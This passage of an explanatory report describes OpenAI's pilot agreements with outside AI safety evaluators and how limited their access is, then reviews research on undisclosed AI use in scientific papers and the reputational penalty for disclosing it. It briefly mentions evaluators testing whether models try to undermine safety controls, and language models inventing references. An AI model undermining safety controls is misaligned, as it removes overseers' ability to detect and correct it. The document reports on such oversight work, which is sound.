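The three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Another of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

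Both accounts could be true. An employee may have broken a confidentiality rule while the company was also narrowing its promise. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious with evaluators. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, so they could learn less even if the written terms stay the same.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

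| Evaluator | What it will examine | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safety controls, and whether OpenAI could detect it | OpenAI chooses which employees it may question |
| METR | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by trial and error | One training run, a narrower subject than METR had proposed |
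| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These agreements differ from the September pledge most clearly in duration. Amodei had proposed ongoing access, and Altman had promised to match it. Apollo Research's team of six will stay for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's assessment lasts six weeks from early December, although OpenAI intends to follow it with a fuller one in early 2027.

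Evaluators also have far less access than employees. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it has privileged access to a handful of models and selected test results, but that this is not comparable to "employee-like" access. It may ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told public radio that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages.

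The largest gap concerns the purpose of embedding evaluators. Amodei wanted them to verify that a company does what it claims, at the level of "nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). The newsletter thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, though OpenAI's September principles had included that question. An evaluator could find that every test it examined was sound without learning whether managers had acted on the results.

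The agreements still give evaluators more than access to a finished model shortly before its release. METR can set its own priorities within the training run. Apollo says that OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce is taking no payment, will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Readers will at least know roughly how much the evaluators could not see. Ontario's health ministry knew less than that about the gaps in hospitals' reports that surgical teams had completed their checklists.

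### How far secrecy justifies the limits

Companies have some good reasons for limiting what evaluators publish, since details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers and details of its training could help competitors. Anthropic responds by showing evaluators what it can't show the public and letting them publish their evidence and conclusions. OpenAI also says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time, and says they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

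Von Arx objects that conversations with employees are how evaluators discover their blind spots. If an employee outside the approved list contacts an Apollo evaluator, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An employee with a complaint may not want the company to know about the conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from unfounded gossip, but it lets the company delay or block publication of a true claim for which only employees have evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can publicly say that OpenAI refused.

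Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to redact reports than to withhold information from evaluators. OpenAI's staff also know its trade secrets, and the company relies on contracts to prevent leaks. Evaluators are a greater risk because they may later work with a rival. But OpenAI's protocols already include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address that risk more directly than restricting which employees an evaluator may question.

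Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, concludes that assessments cannot be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what evaluators investigate. That is a fair objection to calling the November agreements independent audits. The agreements may still be useful, because an evaluator with narrow access can find a serious fault in what it is allowed to examine. Korbak complains that OpenAI promised evaluators the same access as employees, then hired them for specific jobs.

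Anthropic describes METR's access in the same terms as the original pledge. But in December, thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argued that neither company was giving fully employee-like access, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide and find such access expensive and annoying.

### What is binding

Neither the September pledges nor the White House accord is legally enforceable. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and OpenAI has cited it as a reason for its November agreements. But a company that signed it can choose a friendly auditor, ask that auditor a narrow question and still claim to have complied.

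Legal duties cover only part of the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. These are mostly incidents that cause death or injury, or that greatly increase the risk of a catastrophe, so a harmless break-in may not count. The state also keeps the reports confidential. Illinois won't require audits until 2028. By then Anthropic and OpenAI will have had more than a year to establish what an evaluation normally involves, and a weak custom could influence how people interpret the law.

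On 30 November Amodei proposed stronger federal rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to disclose serious incidents, accept embedded evaluators, and be tested and audited by the government or a body it approves. Authorities could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). States could pass stricter laws in most areas. Congress has not adopted these proposals. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

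Some critics object to Amodei's role in writing the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. Amodei seems to accept part of this argument, since he now wants legislation to require what his company had promised voluntarily. A law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which would protect the company's competitive position as well as the public.

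### A norm or a response to a crisis

Within four months of Hugging Face disclosing the attack, two leading developers had agreed to admit outside evaluators. That is very fast compared with most historical cases, but outside evaluation has not yet become a norm. Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord, which does not commit them to embedding evaluators. The leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for embedded evaluation in September, according to the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, but a public endorsement does not oblige a company to act. Chinese developers are not part of the accord.

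OpenAI could also leave easily without breaking any of its November agreements, because the pilots will end by themselves and it could decline to arrange more. A company that did so soon after a well-known incident would face criticism from researchers and perhaps from its own staff. Fewer people might notice if a year had passed without another incident. Similarly, British drivers' caution faded within a few years of the 1967 breath-test law.

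Amodei believes competition for staff can keep such practices going. When a recruit joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This would make it harder for companies to drop the practice, but the evidence is his own recollection. The newsletter thezvi adds that candidates may praise the practice mainly to please Anthropic, which would lead its rivals to overestimate how much recruits care.

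The first test will come in 2027, when OpenAI has to decide whether to replace its pilots with longer and broader assessments. Later tests will be whether companies disclose incidents before the victims do, and whether evaluators can report incidents that a company would rather keep quiet. Favourable reports will be weak evidence that outside evaluation has become a norm, because a company has no reason to end an arrangement that makes it look good. It would be stronger evidence if a company renewed an evaluator's access after a damaging report.

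## Admitting to the use of AI at work and in research

People who admit to using AI in their own work risk being thought lazy, incompetent or untrustworthy. This is a smaller risk than a company takes when it reports its models' failures, since it may be sued over them. Admitting to AI use is a safety practice because language models invent references and make false claims that sound authoritative, and readers who know which parts of a document AI produced know what to check. Unlike the stigma against drink-driving, which falls on the dangerous act, the stigma here also falls on a safety practice.

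In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own. Few workplaces keep records that could confirm this. Hidden use is easier to check in scientific papers, because researchers can compare how many papers show signs of AI writing with how many declare it.

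### How many use AI and how many say so

Language models overuse certain words, such as *delves* and *crucial*. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) compared how often such words appeared in biomedical abstracts in 2024 with the frequency predicted from earlier trends. They concluded that researchers had used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts. This is a minimum because a model can write or edit an abstract without adding any of these words.

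Liang's *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) covers 1.1 million papers and preprints up to September 2024. It also relies on shifts in word frequency, but compares the papers with samples of human and machine writing. By then, its estimates of AI use had reached 22% for computer-science preprints and 9% for the *Nature* group of journals. The weakness of this approach is that the result depends on which model produced the machine samples and what it was asked to write. Two teams that used it on the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 estimated 18% and 35%.

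The newest estimates are much higher. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from the equation

q = (1 − β)p + βr

where q is the share of papers that contain a marker word, p is the share that would contain it if nobody used AI, r is the share of AI-assisted papers that contain it, and β (beta) is the share of papers written with AI's help. Nobody can observe r directly, but it cannot exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − p) / (1 − p). In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained the word *these*, compared with an expected 33%. The older method would simply subtract the two and put AI use at 17% or more. The new one divides the difference by 0.67, which gives at least 25%. With a large set of words, nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one, so the minimum comes close to the true share.

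By this method, 31% of biomedical abstracts in 2024 and 53% in 2025 showed signs of AI writing. For full papers, the figure reached 89% in December 2025. The method was accurate to within two percentage points in simulations, but these could not test its main assumption, that human vocabulary would have kept following its pre-2023 trend. Some authors may have picked up words common in AI writing by reading it, while others now avoid those words. A paper also counts even if a model polished only one paragraph. The rates differ widely by country, from 28% of 2025 papers with a first author in Britain to 85% in South Korea, probably because many authors use AI to improve their English.

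Far fewer authors disclose using AI than appear to use it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI, nearly always requiring disclosure. It also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed using AI to help with the writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, when about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

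He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements. Their count is probably too low, because some journals ask for disclosures elsewhere, including in the submission system, where readers never see them. But other studies also found few disclosures. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) found 1,551 articles with a disclosure among about 2.6 million published in 2024. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found disclosures in 51 of 2,046 empirical articles.

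The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to declare AI use when they submit a manuscript, so it can compare detected use with declared use in the same manuscripts. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detection tool on manuscripts sent to the association's ten journals and flagged 23% of abstracts from 2024. The tool produced few false positives, flagging only 0.22% of abstracts submitted before ChatGPT existed.

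| Papers | Signs of AI writing | Declared AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in all fields, 2024 (Gray) | about 12% | 0.06% |
| Leading journals, early 2025 (He and Bu) | about 17% | 0.43% |
| Submissions to the cancer journals, January–June 2025 | 36% of abstracts | 9% |

Authors in the cancer journals were far more open about using AI than the others, perhaps because they had to answer a question about it before submitting. Even so, only about one author declared AI use for every four flagged abstracts.

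### What people lose by admitting it

Schilke and Reimann's *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. Participants judged supervisors, subordinates, professors and others, on tasks ranging from data analysis to art. More than 5,000 people took part, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, and trust consistently fell. Datbot's company blog post *AI transparency with customers* puts the drop at 18% among investors judging a firm that had used AI in an advertisement, and 20% among a graphic designer's clients.

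Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, meaning that people see the use of AI as not quite proper. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented this loss. It was smaller among people who liked new technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the use of AI.

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments, with 4,439 people, on whether workers are right to fear that using AI will hurt their reputations. Employees expected colleagues to think them less competent, less diligent and lazier if they got help from AI than if they got it elsewhere. Other participants did judge AI users that way, including in comparison with people who had used other software or asked a colleague. *Impressions of employees who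 use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) also describes a hiring task in which participants had a financial stake in choosing well. Those who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

The penalty also appears when the work is identical. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers the same piece of code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. By contrast, the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research in which people were much less critical of using AI for code or schedules than for social tasks, where it suggested that the user didn't care. The engineers may have been stricter because they judge one another on their coding.

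### Where the penalty shrinks or disappears

Later studies have tested disclosure in other settings, though not as exact replications, with mixed results. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites a 2026 study that found a similar loss of trust when journalists disclosed AI use, but also research on advertising in which the effect was positive in some cases and negative in others. All the experiments it reviews come from the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, so the loss of trust may differ elsewhere.

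The clearest exception comes from machine-learning experts. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) gave them three versions of a paper's abstract: one written by people, one generated by a language model, and one written by people and edited by a model. Readers who saw labels saying how each version was written rated all three higher than readers without labels did, and most often preferred the edited one. Readers without labels tended to speculate about where the text came from. In a field where almost everyone uses AI, an honest label may end suspicion that readers would have anyway.

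AI models now help to review papers, and Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, tested whether they penalise papers for disclosing AI use. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and changed only the section on AI use. Six AI reviewers then produced 23,652 reviews. None rated papers significantly lower when they disclosed AI help with writing, code or research than when they stated that the authors had used no AI. But all six marked papers down if the section said that AI had done everything. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when it said that AI had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text while the authors reviewed each step.

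Even a small penalty can matter near the cut-off for acceptance. In a simulation where one AI reviewer decided whether to accept each paper, those three reviewers rejected more of the accepted papers when a single paper disclosed this kind of use. The rejection rate was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than when they reviewed the same paper again without the disclosure. The study is preliminary and used only one wording for most kinds of use. If it is right, authors who have relied heavily on AI have a reason to describe that use vaguely. Leysen and colleagues found no research on whether disclosing AI use changes a human reviewer's rating.

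### Why silence persists

Exposure damages trust more than disclosure does, but a researcher who discloses AI use is certain to lose some trust, while one who stays silent may never be exposed. Suppose that she would lose one unit of trust by admitting AI use and two by being exposed. Staying silent is then better for her reputation if the chance of exposure is below 50%. Word counts can reveal AI use in a large collection of papers but can't identify individual authors. Detection tools can point to individuals, but even at the cancer journals' low error rate, about 22 of every 10,000 abstracts written without AI would be wrongly flagged. The tool also can't distinguish a generated abstract from one that a model translated or tidied up.

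Disclosing AI use can do more harm to a researcher's reputation when few others disclose it. Suppose that 80 of the 100 researchers in a field use AI but only two say so. Of the 98 who stay silent, 78 also use it, so a reader can infer almost nothing from silence. But a reader who assumes that silence means unaided work will think the two who disclosed are less diligent than the other 98. If 70 of the 80 disclosed, they would be the majority of the field, and disclosing would no longer make anyone stand out. Each researcher may therefore keep quiet now, even if they would be willing to disclose once most others did.

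*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) offers some evidence of a "Replicant Effect", in which people distrust AI-written text mainly where they believe that some of the texts around them come from AI and others don't. Disclosure can also get a worse reputation if careful users of AI stay silent, because readers will then mainly see statements from careless ones. Careful users have the most reason to resent being grouped with careless users. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) draws on the economics of markets where buyers can't judge quality to argue that voluntary disclosure will not settle into a workable standard.

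Junior researchers seem to find disclosure hardest. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Springer Nature, which Gray cites, about half of all AI use went undisclosed, but the share was more than three quarters among doctoral students and other early-career researchers. They have less of a reputation to protect them if a reader thinks badly of them for using AI.

Authors also choose which uses to admit. About 80% of those who disclosed in an earlier sample said they had used AI for proofreading or editing, and only 3.5% said it had generated text. After researchers in spring 2024 publicised the words that the models overuse, several of the best-known ones suddenly became less common, while less familiar ones kept spreading. Gray notes that some authors may have decided that *delve* was bad style, but others were probably hiding their use of AI.

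### What journal and conference rules achieved

In 2023 the medical journal editors who had made trial registration a condition of publication told authors to declare their use of AI, but this time authors barely responded. Editors can see when a registration number is missing, but they can't tell an author who used AI and left out the statement from one who had nothing to declare. Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a study of a tool for writing such statements, described disclosure as an "honour" system. Some said they would keep their descriptions vague because they worried about what readers would think.

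He and Bu found that AI writing grew at about the same rate in journals with and without policies. Most policies allow AI and ask only that authors disclose it, so this growth does not necessarily mean the policies failed. But about two thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with a policy, which is roughly those journals' share of the total, so there is little sign that the rules made authors more open. However, He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and papers can take a year to appear.

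Bans have not worked much better. After the cancer journals banned reviewers from using AI in late 2023, flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter and then started rising again.

Computer-science conferences have had more success with disclosure. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosures in 40% of the papers accepted in 2025 by EMNLP, a conference on language technology. At ICLR 2026, which asked authors to put the statement in a separate section, 64% of submissions had one. ICLR then made the section compulsory for 2027. Leysen and colleagues read 160 of the new statements, and none claimed that the authors had used no AI. Among the 159 that described AI as an aid to the work, the most extensive use mentioned was help with the text in 61, help with code in 37, help with research, such as ideas or analysis, in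 37, and research that AI had done largely on its own in 24.

When every author has to complete a section on AI use, not just those who used it, having a statement no longer sets an author apart, and someone who used AI can hide it only by lying. Computer scientists were probably also more comfortable with AI to begin with, so a medical journal that copied the section might get more denials.

Some of the statements comply with the disclosure rules only in form. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three paragraphs, word for word, in 95 unrelated ICLR submissions, and a detection tool classified them as AI-generated. At ICLR 2026, 96.5% of the statements mentioned editing, the use readers mind least, but only 2% mentioned generating artificial data, which researchers consider the use that most needs disclosing.

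### Courts, platforms and labelling law

Courts have focused on the harm that undisclosed AI can cause. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted cases invented by ChatGPT and then stood by them. A few weeks earlier, a judge in Texas had ordered lawyers to certify either that no AI had drafted their filings or that a person had checked anything it wrote. Other judges issued similar orders, but in 2024 the federal appeals court covering Texas decided against a general rule. Lawyers remained responsible for their filings under existing rules.

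There are no good figures on how many lawyers comply with these orders. Invented citations have kept appearing, and a public database run by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases by the end of 2025. The orders may still have prevented some, and the count also rises as more lawyers use AI and more judges look for its mistakes. Courts have an advantage over journals at catching errors because the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look up a suspicious case, but this poses little risk to a lawyer who used AI and checked its work.

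Online platforms rely on declarations and automatic detection. YouTube has required creators to label realistic AI-generated video since 2024. That year, Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" after photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. When the newsletter Indicator tested several platforms in 2025 with about 500 AI-generated posts, the platforms labelled only around 30%. Amazon asks authors to declare AI-generated books but doesn't show buyers the answer, so readers make their own accusations in reviews.

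The labelling rules in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Developers must mark AI-generated output in a form that software can detect, although an amendment gave systems already on the market a few more months to comply. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Most office documents and scientific papers therefore need no label, so the Act does little to stop people from presenting a chatbot's report as their own work. It is too early for evidence of compliance.

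### The case against blanket disclosure

Disclosing AI use is informative only if some authors don't use it. If 89% of biomedical papers involve AI, a disclosure adds little to what readers could have guessed. It may also mislead readers who take it as a sign of poor work before they can see how the authors checked the model's output. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) makes this argument and concludes that readers need evidence that the output was checked as well as evidence that AI was used.

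Blanket rules can also penalise people for harmless help. Researchers who disclose that AI translated their paper may reveal that English is not their first language, which could prejudice a reviewer against them. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, adds that authors may fear getting a lower score if they declare AI use, and may also fear being suspected if they submit important findings in awkward English and declare no AI use.

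Many journals exempt light editing from disclosure, but leave authors to decide what counts as light. One critic quoted in Bradford's *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use* wants publishers to drop the exemption because nobody can define it. Gray also favours fuller disclosure, because readers who can't tell text that AI translated from text it wrote entirely may come to distrust both.

Mohapatra and Pruthi propose asking about particular tasks instead. They had 109 computer scientists rate how necessary it was to disclose AI use in 21 tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always):

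| Task | Average rating | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Generating artificial data sets | 4.02 | Mandatory |
| Proposing new hypotheses | 3.54 | Mandatory |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | Recommended |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | Recommended |
| Finding relevant literature | 2.46 | Optional |

The ratings rose by about half a point if the author had supervised the AI loosely, and fell by almost as much if the supervision was close. Opinions varied widely, and the respondents were volunteers from one field, so the exact boundaries mean little. It is also odd to make disclosure optional when AI is used to find literature, since models invent references.

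The more useful part of the proposal is a standard form on which every author says which of the mandatory tasks involved AI, which didn't, and how they checked the results. Like ICLR's compulsory section, everyone must answer it, but its questions cover the uses readers care about. Mohapatra and Pruthi would also hide any mention of language help from reviewers until the reviewers had made their decision. Authors could still lie on the form or copy someone else's answers.
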